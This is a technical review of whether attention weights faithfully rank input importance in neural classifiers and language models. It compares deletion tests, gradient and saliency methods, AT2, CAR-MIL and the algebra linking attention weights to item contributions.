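The upper rows support the sceptics' case more than the paper's title suggests. On IMDB, a properly trained model matched the ordinary one while attending to largely different words. On the diabetes notes, the adversary lost accuracy at this distance, although a smaller λ gave an F1 of 0.775 at a distance of 0.41. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that such results "should provide pause" to anyone looking for one true account of the model in its attention weights. They also trained eight ordinary models from different random starting points, and on some data the models' attention already differed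 considerably.

The lower rows are evidence for attention. The ordinary weights helped the word-level network on all four datasets, and on three of them the network did much worse with the adversary's weights. Ordinary training evidently found words that carry information about the label.

The adversary's weights may still be faithful to the adversary. A BiLSTM can copy the information in "superb" into the vector of a neighbouring word and then attend to the neighbour. The weight would correctly locate the vector that the model used, but a word-level network given the same weights would receive only the uninformative neighbouring word. The test is therefore evidence that ordinary attention indicates which words are relevant to the label in these datasets, but it doesn't settle whether the weights are faithful to the original words.

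### Removing items in order of weight

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, directly tested how well attention weights rank inputs by importance. They trained classifiers to sort Yahoo questions into ten topics and to predict the ratings of reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. Some classifiers applied attention to all the words of a text, while others first combined the words into sentence vectors and applied attention to those.

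They removed items at the final attention layer by setting their weights to zero and rescaling the rest to sum to one. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, removing the first item leaves 0.6 and 0.4. They did not rerun the encoder that precedes the attention layer, so the test shows only whether a weight reflects the importance of the vector it multiplies, not whether it reflects the importance of a word.

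Serrano and Smith began by removing either the item with the highest weight or another item chosen at random. Removing the highest-weighted item nearly always changed the output probabilities more. When it did not, the two weights tended to be close. But even when the weights differed by as much as 0.4, the difference in effect was often close to zero.

The results for changed decisions were similar. With the recurrent classifier that used attention over sentences, removing the top sentence changed the predicted topic in 8.7% of Yahoo questions when removing the random sentence did not. The reverse happened in 1.3%. In about 90%, neither removal changed the topic, although the questions averaged only six sentences. Across the four datasets, neither removal changed the prediction in 84% to 90% of cases. One likely reason is that several sentences in a question can each reveal its topic, such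 as sport.

Because single removals so rarely changed a decision, Serrano and Smith went on to remove items one after another until it changed. A good ranking should reach that point quickly. The ideal comparison would be the smallest set of items whose removal changes the decision, but finding it would mean testing every possible subset. They compared four orders instead:

- random order
- attention weight, highest first
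- the gradient of the winning class's probability with respect to each attention weight, highest first
- the product of this gradient and the attention weight, highest first

In a two-class linear classifier, the gradient with respect to an item's attention weight aᵢ is proportional to the item's score cᵢ, and the gradient times the weight is proportional to the item's contribution aᵢcᵢ. Ranking by either quantity therefore uses information about the classifier's output that the weight alone lacks.

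Attention order often beat random order, but it was far from the best available. Sixteen of the 24 classifiers had an encoder that mixed information between items. In ten of these 16, gradient order needed fewer removals than attention order on more than half of the test texts. In all 16, gradient order needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as attention order did. Ordering items by the product of the two usually did slightly better still.

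In 14 of the 24 classifiers, removing the first item in the attention order changed the decision more often than removing the first item in the gradient order. The gradient's advantage comes mostly from texts that need several removals. However, the product's first item did better than attention's in all 24, so the product is a better choice than the raw weight even for a reader who wants only one item.

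The number of items that had to be removed to change a decision depended heavily on the encoder. Recurrent classifiers often kept their decision until most items had been removed, and for some combinations of classifier and removal order, the median text lost nearly all of its items first. Classifiers whose encoder mixed only nearby words changed their decisions much sooner. In classifiers with no encoder to mix words, ranking by attention did about as well as ranking by gradients or better, although ranking by the product of the two often still required fewer removals. Serrano and Smith infer that recurrent encoders spread the evidence in a few words over many vectors, so no ranking can find a short list of decisive items.

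Serrano and Smith conclude that attention "noisily predicts" importance and is "by no means a fail-safe indicator". This claim is weaker than Jain and Wallace's title, "Attention is not Explanation", and fits the data better. High weights carry information, but gradients can usually provide a more efficient ranking.

### Methods built to measure input influence

In 2020, Bastings and Filippova observed that researchers who use attention as an explanation usually want to know which inputs mattered most to a prediction, and that the implied reader is a developer who needs a faithful answer. They saw no reason to prefer attention to input saliency methods, which exist for that purpose.

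Three common saliency methods follow the calculation from the input words to the output, while an attention weight describes one point in the middle, after an encoder may have mixed the words. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient for a word by the word's input vector, so the score reflects both the word itself and how sensitive the model is at that position. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a neutral input to the real one, because the gradient at the real input can be close to zero when the model is already certain. Occlusion scores each word by how much the output changes when the word is removed. Bastings and Filippova argue that saving computation is a weak reason to use attention, since many saliency methods need at most one forward and one backward pass through the network. Of these three, only gradient × input stays within that limit, because integrated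 gradients needs a new gradient at every step along its path and occlusion needs a separate run for every word.

In one study, researchers trained models to give certain words little attention, and showed that the models still used those words. A model has to be deliberately trained to do this, but the result shows that a low attention weight does not prove that an item had no influence.

The main problem with their advice is that saliency methods disagree with one another. *Order in the Court* (2021) compared explanation methods, including attention, on a BiLSTM and a small transformer. According to Lopardo and colleagues, it concluded that agreement between methods should not count as evidence of quality without a proper ground truth. This also weakens the evidence from Jain and Wallace's correlations, because a low correlation with gradients could reflect a fault in the gradients. Bastings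 and Filippova themselves warn that some saliency methods are unreliable, and that removing words can produce texts unlike anything in the training data.

*Reading Why* (Tongloy, Pongsopa and Jomtarak, November 2026) shows how much the choice matters. The researchers trained a small two-layer transformer on sentence pairs like those in SNLI. They ranked the words of 1,000 test pairs by several methods and deleted words to see whether the answer changed. People had also marked the words they considered decisive. For attention, the researchers averaged the weight each word received over both layers, all heads and all the words attending to it.

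| Ranking | Deleting the top word changes the answer | Deleting the five lowest words changes the answer | Share of top words that people marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 34% | 5.2% | 54% |
| Attention × gradient | 40% | 3.6% | 55% |
| Integrated gradients | 32% | 9.9% | 46% |
| Gradient × input | 14% | 28.9% | 40% |
| Leave-one-out | 55% | 0.3% | 50% |
| Random | 5–6% | 19–20% | 35% |

Attention easily beat gradient × input and was about level with integrated gradients. The words that gradient × input ranked lowest mattered more than words chosen at random. Leave-one-out did best, as expected because the test also deletes words, but it needs one run per word. The last column is poor evidence for any method, because ranking the words from last to first matched 59% of the marked words.

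These positions depend on the network. Tongloy and colleagues also built a transformer that replaces the softmax and the other non-linear steps with squared quantities. In that model, deleting the word ranked highest by gradient × input changed the answer in 43% of pairs, compared with 31% for the word ranked highest by attention. The advice to replace attention with a saliency method is therefore too broad. Attention × gradient, which resembles Serrano and Smith's product, beat raw attention at the top of the ranking in both transformers.

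### Beyond recurrent text classifiers

Several of the 2019 findings apply only to classifiers with recurrent encoders. These include the low correlations in Jain and Wallace's table and the very late changes of decision in Serrano and Smith's tests. Wiegreffe and Pinter also used BiLSTMs as their adversaries, and tested only two-way classification. Bastings and Filippova note that text classification may be an unrepresentative task. They cite a study in which random attention weights hardly affected text classifiers, while equal weights made machine translation substantially worse.

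Basic attention pooling over image patches computes each patch's vector separately, so it is more like the 2019 models that had no mixing encoder. In those models, attention agreed better with other scores and did about as well as gradients in the removal tests. In the variant that Castro-Macías and colleagues tested, a transformer mixes the patches before the attention layer scores them, so the results against treating attention weights as importance scores are more relevant.

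Large language models raise a further problem because they have many attention layers, and a user must choose which layer's weights to rank by. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) used the last layer's weights from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They kept or removed words at random, with probabilities based on each method's scores, and adjusted those scores so that every method kept the same expected number of words. The table shows averages over three classification tasks and two text-generation tasks, and higher values are better.

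| Test | Attention | Four gradient-based methods | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping high-scoring words, one model | 0.493 | 0.500–0.505 | 0.427 |
| Keeping high-scoring words, the other model | 0.461 | 0.458–0.467 | 0.365 |
| Removing high-scoring words, one model | 0.768 | 0.864–0.887 | 0.779 |
| Removing high-scoring words, the other model | 0.507 | 0.490–0.517 | 0.499 |

Keeping the words with high attention weights preserved the output much better than keeping random words, and about as well as keeping the words chosen by gradient-based methods. Removing the high-attention words damaged the output about as much as removing random ones. Repeated evidence in the input could explain this pattern, because the high-attention words may be sufficient for the output without being necessary. In one of the two models, however, the gradient-based methods found words whose removal mattered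 more.

Dangal and Shakya (2026) point out in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* that most of the debate concerned classifiers. They extended the altered-weights experiment to models that generate text, adding a constant to the attention logits of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in GPT-2, two Llama models and OPT-1.3B. At the largest setting, these tokens received 16% to 24% more attention. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or the smaller Llama model, and they got worse in preliminary tests of the larger one. In OPT, the effects were mixed and roughly cancelled out. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens matter because of what their vectors contain, not because of the attention they receive.

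Their evidence for this is limited. They confirmed the increase in attention only for tokens five positions away, but the missing effects are at much longer distances. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies, because nobody trained these models to work with the altered weights.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) avoids that objection because it doesn't alter the weights. The study told a language model not to use a particular word, then measured attention at the point where the model either avoided the word or used it. The forbidden word in the instruction received an average weight of 0.012 when the model avoided it and 0.011 when the model used it. This difference was too small to explain why the model followed the instruction in one case and not the other.

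*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments that switch off parts of the attention mechanism. It recommends using attention maps only to suggest which components matter, then intervening on the model to check. For a ranking, that check is a deletion test.

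## The case for correcting attention weights before ranking with them

Serrano and Smith found that removing items in order of attention weight usually works better than removing them at random, and that ordering them by weight multiplied by a gradient works better still. Researchers who favor correcting the weights accept both results. They think attention weights carry information about relevance, but that a good ranking needs more than the weights alone and should be checked by intervening on the model, for instance by deleting items.

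Some corrections use the size of the vectors that the weights multiply, the measured effects of deletions, or human relevance labels. Others change how the model is trained, average the weights of several trained models, or calibrate passage scores so that they are comparable between questions.

### Scaling by the length of the value vector

The vector that an attention weight multiplies is the item's value vector. In attention pooling this is the item vector hᵢ. Because even a large weight has little effect on a vector close to zero, the simplest correction multiplies the weight by the vector's length:

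scoreᵢ = aᵢ‖vᵢ‖

*Scaling Down, LiTting Up* (Tamber, Pradeep and Lin, 2023) uses this score to rank search results. Its model, LiT5-Score, takes a question and 100 retrieved passages and generates an answer. It encodes each passage separately, so a passage's vectors contain no information from the other passages, and it attends to all the passages while generating the answer. A passage's score is the scaled weight averaged over tokens, attention heads and layers. Training used questions and answers but no labels showing which passages were relevant.

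The table gives NDCG@10 on two public test sets. BM25, a standard formula based on word counts, supplied the 100 passages that the other methods reordered.

| Ranking method | 2019 test set | 2020 test set |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.480 |
| LiT5-Score, 220 million parameters | 0.689 | 0.662 |
| LiT5-Score, 770 million parameters | 0.720 | 0.678 |
| LiT5-Score, 3 billion parameters | 0.700 | 0.657 |
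| MonoT5, 3 billion parameters, trained on relevance labels | 0.718 | 0.689 |

The middle-sized LiT5-Score model roughly matched a larger model trained on relevance labels. The largest LiT5-Score model did worse than the middle-sized one, and a second pass through the training data lowered its scores to 0.676 and 0.645. But the largest model ranked passages best on a separate group of question-answering collections.

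These results support ranking by attention, but they don't show how much the scaling helped, because Tamber and colleagues give no figures for unscaled weights. Tamber and colleagues credit the scaling to a 2022 paper by Izacard and colleagues, which found that scaled weights measured passage relevance better than unscaled ones.

A length is never negative, so the scaled score can't show whether an item counts for or against a prediction. Suppose three items have equal weights of 1/3 and the value vectors (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 3), and the final classifier uses only the first number of the average. All three scaled scores are 1, but the contributions are 1, −1 and 0. If the final classifier is linear and has no constant term, the scaled score limits the size of the contribution, so an item with a score near zero contributes little. An item with a high score can also contribute little or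 nothing, as the third item does here.

### Learning which attention heads to use

Each layer of a large language model has many attention heads, which attend to different things. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example in which a model read a report of an American football game and answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal. One head put high weights on "27", "21" and "25", the distances of the kicker's three field goals. Two others attended mostly to unrelated words. When the researchers averaged the weights across all the heads, a seemingly arbitrary token got the highest score.

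Their method, AT2, gives each head a coefficient and fits the coefficients to the results of ablations, which are runs of the model with parts of the input removed. Each training example is a prompt with the model's response. For each example, the researchers draw random ablations that keep each item with probability 1/2. Let kᵢ be 1 if item i is kept and 0 if it is removed. They run the model on what remains and record f(k), the probability that it would still generate the same response.

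They also take the attention weights from the original run. For head h, Aₕ(i) is the total weight on item i's tokens, averaged over the tokens of the response. An item's relevance score is a weighted sum over heads:

τᵢ = θ₁A₁(i) + θ₂A₂(i) + … + θ_H A_H(i)

The predicted result of an ablation is the sum of the scores of the items that remain:

f̂(k) = k₁τ₁ + k₂τ₂ + … + kₘτₘ

Training adjusts the coefficients θ so that f̂(k) correlates as closely as possible with the log-odds of f(k). The coefficients start out equal, which is the same as averaging the heads. After training they stay fixed, and scoring a new example requires only its attention weights.

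Suppose one head gives three items weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Averaging the heads gives the first and third items the same score, 0.4. If ablations show that the first head's weights indicate relevance better, and the heads get coefficients of 2 and 0.1, the scores become 1.41, 0.42 and 0.27. Coefficients can also be negative, so these scores can be negative too, unlike the scaled weights.

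Removing about half the items at once also helps detect repeated evidence, which deleting one item at a time can miss. A random ablation removes both of two interchangeable passages about a quarter of the time, so both can receive credit in the fitted scores.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained AT2 on 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using news summaries and three question-answering datasets. They also tested it on a DeepSeek reasoning model, where the items included sentences or tokens from the model's intermediate reasoning. In one test, they removed the five highest-scoring items and measured how much the log-probability of the response fell. In the other, they made random ablations and compared the order of the predicted effects with the order of the actual effects.

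AT2 beat averaged attention and a gradient score in every test. It did about as well as a method that fits a new linear model to each example from many fresh ablations, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did poorly. AT2's coefficients worked about as well when trained on general instructions as when trained on the task itself. The tests give AT2 an advantage over averaged attention and gradients because its coefficients come from the same kind of ablation that the tests use. The per-example method has the same advantage, so comparing AT2 with it is fairer.

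AT2 can't improve the ranking from the basic attention pooling classifier, because the classifier has a single head and AT2 therefore has only one coefficient. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking.

### Training a classifier to depend on its attention

Two methods from 2026 instead change how the attention layer learns in pathology classifiers. In *Counterfactual Intervention in Attention Multiple Instance Learning For Digital Pathology*, Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026) train a classifier, CIA-MIL, to increase how much its attention contributes to the prediction for the slide. They measure this contribution by comparing the learned weights with random ones.

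This is a form of counterfactual attention learning, which Rao, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Attention Learning for Fine-Grained Visual Categorization and Re-identification*, developed for tasks such as telling apart bird species. Let F(a) be the list of class scores that the classifier gives with its learned attention a, and F(r) the list it gives for the same image with random attention r. Their loss is

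effect = F(a) − F(r)

loss = CE(effect, y) + ordinary classification loss

CE is cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which is small when the correct class y scores much higher than the rest. If the correct class scores 2 with the learned attention and 1.8 with random attention, the effect is only 0.2. The first term then stays large even if the prediction is right, because the attention contributed little to that prediction. On the bird photographs, the added term raised accuracy from 89.3% to 90.6%.

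The classifier will label a slide that is mostly tumour as tumour even with random attention. The small effect of the learned attention therefore doesn't indicate a bad ranking, but the loss still penalises the small effect.

Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026), in *CAR-MIL*, object that random weights give no control over what changes. Their second method trains an alternative set of weights alongside the main one. Both sets use the same item vectors and the same final classifier, so any difference in the prediction comes from the attention. With main logits e and alternative logits e′, the loss is

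loss = CE(F(e), y) + α · CE(F(e) − F(e′), y) + λ · D(e, e′)

The first term trains the main prediction. The α term is small when the main weights give much stronger evidence for the correct class than the alternative weights do. For example, if the main weights score the correct class 2 and the wrong class 0, and the alternative weights score them 1.5 and 0.5, this term is 0.31 before multiplication by α. It would be 0.69 if the two sets of weights gave identical scores. The λ term keeps the two sets of logits close, so the alternative weights have to weaken the prediction while moving little attention. D is either the average absolute difference between the logits or one minus their cosine similarity, which compares only their direction.

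For a linear final classifier, the class score changes with the logit of item i at the rate aᵢ(cᵢ − s), which also governs ordinary training. Chraki and colleagues use this expression to show that the alternative weights are most effective when they take attention from the items that most strongly support the correct class, or add it to items that oppose that class. The expression restores the sign that scaling by length loses. But it still includes the factor aᵢ, so an item with almost no attention has little effect in this calculation, no matter how strong its evidence is.

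### Ranking quality after the change in training

The CAR-MIL experiments include two tasks with handwritten digits, where the labeling rule also determines which digits count for or against a label. In the pairs task, a collection is positive if it contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4, so a 3 matters only if there is also a 2 or a 4. The other task has four classes, for collections with an 8, a 9, both or neither.

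The measure is AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. The columns marked "both" show the average of the scores for finding supporting digits and finding opposing ones. To rank the opposing digits, the researchers reversed the weights for ordinary attention and used the alternative weights for CAR-MIL.

| Ranking | Pairs: supporting | Pairs: both | 8 and 9: supporting | 8 and 9: both |
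|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.542 | 0.542 | 0.306 | 0.312 |
| Ordinary attention pooling | 0.769 | 0.615 | 0.868 | 0.531 |
| Same classifier, run on each digit alone | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.879 | 0.877 |
| CAR-MIL | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.868 | 0.897 |

In the pairs task, CAR-MIL ranked the supporting digits better, but it also classified the collections better (AUROC of 0.941 against 0.857). Part of the ranking gain may therefore come from a classifier that had learned the task more fully.

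In the task with 8s and 9s, CAR-MIL was better than ordinary attention at finding opposing digits but not supporting ones. The averages imply that reversing the ordinary attention ranking scores about 0.19 on opposing digits, compared with about 0.32 for a random ranking and about 0.93 for CAR-MIL. The reversed ranking does worse than chance because ordinary attention placed the opposing digits near the top, so it would have been a mistake to read its weights as support for the class.

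The gains on real slides are smaller. The next table gives AUROC for distinguishing two types of breast cancer, distinguishing two types of lung cancer, predicting a mutation in the TP53 gene and detecting tumour in CAMELYON16. For BRACS, a set of breast biopsies with seven classes, it gives balanced accuracy, the average accuracy over the classes. The last column is the AUPRC of the attention ranking against the outlined tumour.

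| Classifier | Breast | Lung | TP53 | BRACS | CAMELYON16 | CAMELYON16 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention pooling | 0.953 | 0.976 | 0.740 | 0.382 | 0.987 | 0.932 |
| CIA-MIL | 0.945 | 0.965 | 0.775 | 0.376 | 0.992 | 0.929 |
| CAR-MIL, absolute difference | 0.955 | 0.980 | 0.764 | 0.408 | 0.999 | 0.948 |
| CAR-MIL, cosine | 0.950 | 0.975 | 0.781 | 0.431 | 0.993 | 0.917 |

The largest classification gains are on the two hardest tasks, and even these are small compared with the variation between runs. On TP53, the standard deviation is 0.043 for ordinary pooling and 0.041 for the cosine version. Chraki and colleagues report that no competing attention method was significantly better than CAR-MIL on any dataset, which is a weaker result than showing that CAR-MIL is significantly better than ordinary pooling.

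Only one of the three modified classifiers ranked tumour patches better than ordinary attention. The cosine version had the best scores on TP53 and BRACS but the worst patch ranking in the table, so the choice of version depends on the purpose.

Adding the same loss terms to other designs helped unevenly. DSMIL, which scores patches by comparing them with the most suspicious one, improved its patch score from 0.806 to 0.878. TransMIL, which uses a transformer to mix the patches, went from 0.282 to 0.326. Although TransMIL had classified the slides almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999, its attention still located the tumour poorly after the correction. TransMIL computes attention only approximately, so the researchers had to use a substitute for its logits.

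Both new methods did better than the ordinary classifier in deletion tests. When Chraki and colleagues removed patches in order of importance, the confidence of CAR-MIL and CIA-MIL fell steadily, while that of the ordinary classifier sometimes rose again. For CAR-MIL, they ranked patches by the difference between its two sets of attention scores, so the result reflects both sets together, not the main weights alone.

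The test also compares different classifiers. A steeper fall may mean that the new classifier ranks patches more faithfully, or that it relies on fewer patches and has less other evidence to use. Both methods train a new classifier, so they can't correct the heat maps of one that a hospital already uses.

### Fitting a scorer to relevance labels

A researcher who has some relevance labels can fit the relevance score to them directly. Yamada, Sato and Shindo (2017) did this in *Ensemble of Neural Classifiers for Scoring Knowledge Base Triples*, for a competition on facts about people. The task was to score, from 0 to 7, how relevant each of a person's listed professions or nationalities is to that person. For example, a database may list Barack Obama as a politician, a lawyer, a law professor and an author.

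The researchers trained 32 classifiers, with different texts and settings, to predict a person's profession or nationality from words and linked Wikipedia pages. An attention layer weighted the words and pages. The training data included only people with a single listed value for the attribute being predicted.

They then fitted a second model, a set of regression trees, to 677 pairs that already had relevance scores. Its inputs were the classifiers' probabilities and raw class scores, how far these were from the highest and lowest among the person's listed values, and how often two professions occur together. Attention weights were not among the inputs, so they affected the result only through the classifiers, where attention raised accuracy slightly, from 84.5% to 85.4% in the best profession model.

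Yamada and colleagues looked at the words with the largest weights. "Physicists", "economists" and "mathematicians" came first, but the top ten also included "draftexpress" and "aoni". They treated the list as a check on what the classifier had learned. One version of their scorer came within two points of the reference score on 82% of the 710 test pairs. Another version had the best rank agreement in the competition but lower accuracy, at 77%.

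This method ranks possible labels for a person, while attention weights rank the words used to choose a label. The scorer is also meant to measure what people consider relevant, whereas AT2's coefficients are meant to measure what affects the model. Running more ablations for AT2 would therefore not reveal that readers think of Obama as a politician before a lawyer.

### Costs, and what attention adds to ablations

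None of the other corrections needs relevance labels for individual items, but their computing costs differ widely.

| Correction | Cost in advance | Cost for each new example | Relevance labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling by vector length | None | Negligible | None |
| AT2 | About 64,000 runs of the language model | Less than half a run | None |
| CAR-MIL with attention pooling | Training a new classifier | Under 0.1% more computation | None |
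| Yamada and colleagues' scorer | Training 32 classifiers and a second model | Running the selected classifiers | 677 scored pairs |

Direct ablation, the per-example alternative to AT2, needs at least 32 runs of the model for each example to give similar results. AT2 therefore takes less total compute after roughly 2,000 examples. To explain a hundred documents, direct ablation takes far less compute.

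Attention weights help most when only a few ablations are run per example. Cohen-Wang and colleagues ranked the passages supplied with 4,000 questions, kept only the highest-ranked ones and asked the model again. Answers improved more with passages ranked by AT2 than with passages ranked by a fresh set of 32 ablations. The researchers treat rankings from many more ablations per example as a near-ideal reference. Attention saves computation here by reusing what earlier ablations revealed about each head.

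There is less reason to correct attention weights in ordinary attention pooling, because running the classifier on one item alone gives that item's score, cᵢ, without using attention. In the digit experiments above, this score ranked the supporting digits slightly better than attention did in both tasks, and did far better when opposing digits were also counted. But it can't show that a 3 matters because of a 4 elsewhere in the collection, which may be why CAR-MIL did better in the pairs task.

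Single deletions are almost free in such a classifier. If the final classifier is linear and each logit depends only on its own item, removing item i rescales the other weights and changes the score by exactly

s − s₋ᵢ = aᵢ(cᵢ − s) / (1 − aᵢ)

where s₋ᵢ is the score without the item. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and item scores of 2, −1 and 0, the example scores 0.7 and the three removal effects are 1.3, −0.73 and −0.18. The attention weight is a necessary part of this formula, but so are the item's own score and the score of the whole example, and the classifier has already computed everything needed to obtain them.

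The shortcut fails when a transformer mixes the items before pooling, because the transformer must then be run again for each deletion. TransMIL needs about 25 billion multiplications and additions for a slide of 10,000 patches, so deleting each patch in turn would take about 250 trillion. Random ablations that remove many patches at once would need fewer runs, and a classifier with several heads could reuse their results on other slides, as AT2 does for text.

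## Does a larger attention weight mean a larger contribution?

A larger attention weight does not necessarily mean a larger contribution, because an item's contribution also depends on the score the classifier would give that item alone. For attention pooling followed by a linear classifier, simple algebra shows when the items with the largest weights also contribute most. In deeper networks, the rankings by weight and by contribution can differ for additional reasons.

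### Contribution and removal effect

As shown earlier, a linear final classifier with no constant term gives the output

s = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + aₘcₘ

where aᵢ is item i's attention weight, cᵢ is its score alone and aᵢcᵢ is its contribution. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Attention-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Pathological Image Classification*, derive the same sum for tissue slides.

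Deleting item i takes aᵢcᵢ out of the sum. The remaining weights add up to 1 − aᵢ, and the softmax rescales them to sum to one, so the new output is

s₋ᵢ = (s − aᵢcᵢ) / (1 − aᵢ)

Subtracting this from s gives the earlier formula for the removal effect:

s − s₋ᵢ = aᵢ(cᵢ − s) / (1 − aᵢ)

The contribution therefore compares an item's score with zero, while the removal effect compares it with the score of the whole example. The two can have opposite signs, as they do in this example, where the output is 0.36.

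| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Score alone | 0.1 | 2.0 | −3.0 |
| Contribution | 0.06 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| Output without the item | 0.75 | −0.34 | 0.73 |
| Removal effect | −0.39 | 0.70 | −0.37 |

Item 1 has the largest weight but adds almost nothing to the output. Removing it raises the output, because its weight passes to items 2 and 3, whose weighted average score is 0.75. Only removing item 2 makes the output negative and changes the predicted class, but item 2 ranks second by weight.

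Most classifiers also have a constant term b. Cai and colleagues keep it separate from the items, but because the weights sum to one, it can equally well go into every item's score:

b + a₁c₁ + … + aₘcₘ = a₁(c₁ + b) + … + aₘ(cₘ + b)

The output stays the same, but the ranking by contribution may change. With b = 3 in the example above, the item scores become 3.1, 5 and 0, and the contributions become 1.86, 1.50 and 0, which puts the items in the same order as their weights. The removal effects don't change, because b cancels in cᵢ − s. Anyone who ranks by contribution should therefore state how they treated the constant term.

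### When the rankings agree

Ranking by weight gives the same order as ranking by contribution if no item has a negative score and an item with a larger weight never has a lower score. Under these conditions, any two items with aᵢ ≥ aⱼ also have cᵢ ≥ cⱼ ≥ 0, so aᵢcᵢ ≥ aⱼcⱼ.

This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. If two items both have positive scores, ranking them by weight gives the wrong order only when the lower-weighted item's score is larger by a greater factor than its weight is smaller. In the example, item 1 has twice the weight of item 2, but item 2 has twenty times the score, so item 2 contributes more. If a tumour patch has a hundred times the weight of a healthy one, the healthy patch would need more than a hundred times the score to contribute more. Ranking by weight is therefore safer when the weights differ by large factors than when they are nearly equal.

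The condition doesn't guarantee that removal effects follow the same order. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and scores of 2, 1 and 1, the contributions are 1.0, 0.3 and 0.2, but the removal effects are 0.50, −0.21 and −0.13, so the second and third items swap places. The top item stays first because no other item has a larger weight or a higher score. If all the items have the same score, every removal effect is zero, however uneven the weights are.

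A slide with many interchangeable tumour patches can come close to this last case.

Li and Su ran deletion tests on nine datasets with nine types of classifier. Removing the patches with the highest attention changed macro-F1, the average of the per-class F1 scores, by only 0.033. Keeping only those patches lowered it by 0.078. They treat both results as failures of attention because the selected patches were neither necessary nor sufficient.

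The formulas may partly explain this. Suppose a group of patches has total weight A, and its average score differs from that of the other patches by d. In a linear classifier, removing the group shifts the output by A × d, and keeping only the group shifts it by (1 − A) × d. Keeping only the group therefore changes the output more than removing it when the group has less than half the total weight. This can't explain the exact figures, because macro-F1 is calculated from class decisions and several of the nine classifiers are not linear.

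Li and Su's results for breast biopsies show more directly that ranking by weight misses patches that matter to the prediction. Keeping only the eight patches with the highest attention lowered the predicted probability by 0.077 on average, compared with 0.176 for eight random patches and 0.018 for eight patches chosen by a search for sufficient groups.

### Items that count against the prediction

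An attention weight is never negative, so it can't show whether an item raised or lowered the output. Cai and colleagues point out that typical healthy patches can receive high attention because they are strong evidence that a slide is healthy. In basic attention pooling, the scoring network scores each patch separately, so a patch that looks the same gets the same high attention logit in a tumour slide, where it lowers the tumour score.

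To rank patches, Cai and colleagues multiply the exponential of the logit by the patch's own score:

exp(eᵢ) × cᵢ

Within one slide, this gives the same order as aᵢcᵢ because the softmax divides every exponential by the same total. The sign shows whether the patch counts for or against the class. *Beyond attention* (Bonnaffé, Hamdy and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to prostate cancer after training, with maps that combine the attention and prediction for each tile of tissue. *Understanding Attention for Text Classification* (Sun and Lu, 2020) also analyses both a polarity score and an attention score for each word.

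### What gradients and LIME contain that attention lacks

Lopardo and colleagues derived mathematically how attention relates to two other kinds of explanation. Their classifier has one multi-head attention layer followed by a linear output layer. A special classification token supplies the query, a vector that the layer compares with each word to compute the word's logit.

Their first theorem gives the gradient of the output with respect to a word's input vector. For a single head, it is

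gradientᵢ = aᵢ × [g + (cᵢ − s) r]

The vector g describes how the word's own score changes with its input vector, and r describes how the word's logit changes with it. Both vectors are the same for every word in the text. Unlike the attention weight, the gradient depends on the output layer, through g and the scores cᵢ and s.

Lopardo and colleagues consider a word whose value vector is close to the weighted average, so that cᵢ is close to s and only aᵢg remains. They note that a positive weight can then produce a negative explanation. However, g is the same for every word, so in a one-head model all such words get the same sign, and ranking them by gradient length gives the same order as ranking them by attention. The gradient alone therefore doesn't separate such words into those that support the prediction and those that oppose it.

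Gradient × input does better here. For this classifier, it equals

aᵢcᵢ + aᵢ(cᵢ − s)eᵢ

where eᵢ is the logit. The first term is exactly the word's contribution. The second reflects how the word's weight would change, and it can alter the ranking when the logit is large.

The second theorem concerns LIME, a method that explains a prediction by removing words at random. LIME chooses how many distinct words to remove, picks them at random and replaces every occurrence with a placeholder for unknown words. It runs the classifier on many such altered texts, then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which words are present. Altered texts that are closer to the original count for more. The fitted coefficient of each word is its importance. For one head and a large number of altered texts, the coefficient is approximately

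1.5 × (aᵢcᵢ − aᵢ′cᵢ′)

where aᵢ′cᵢ′ is what the placeholder would contribute at the same position in a text made entirely of placeholders. If the placeholder contributes nothing, LIME ranks words by their contributions.

If the output layer gives a word a score of zero, the word's attention weight drops out of the LIME formula, however large it is. Lopardo and colleagues see this as an advantage of LIME, because later stages of the model have cancelled the word. But the word can still affect the output by taking attention weight from other words. For example, if it has half the total weight, the text's score is half what it would be without the word. In the theorem's setting, LIME largely misses this effect because the placeholder that replaces the word also takes up attention.

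### Limits of the theorems

The LIME theorem assumes that a text has no repeated words and is short compared with the longest input the model accepts. Lopardo and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation holds only for large texts and input windows. On real film reviews with repeated words, the average distance between the predicted and actual LIME coefficients was 0.808 per review, which is hard to judge without knowing the size of the coefficients.

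More importantly for ranking, the theorem also assumes that the exponentials of the logits stay between two fixed positive limits as the input window grows, so every word's weight must shrink towards zero. This excludes long texts in which a single word keeps a large share of the attention, where ranking by attention looks most useful.

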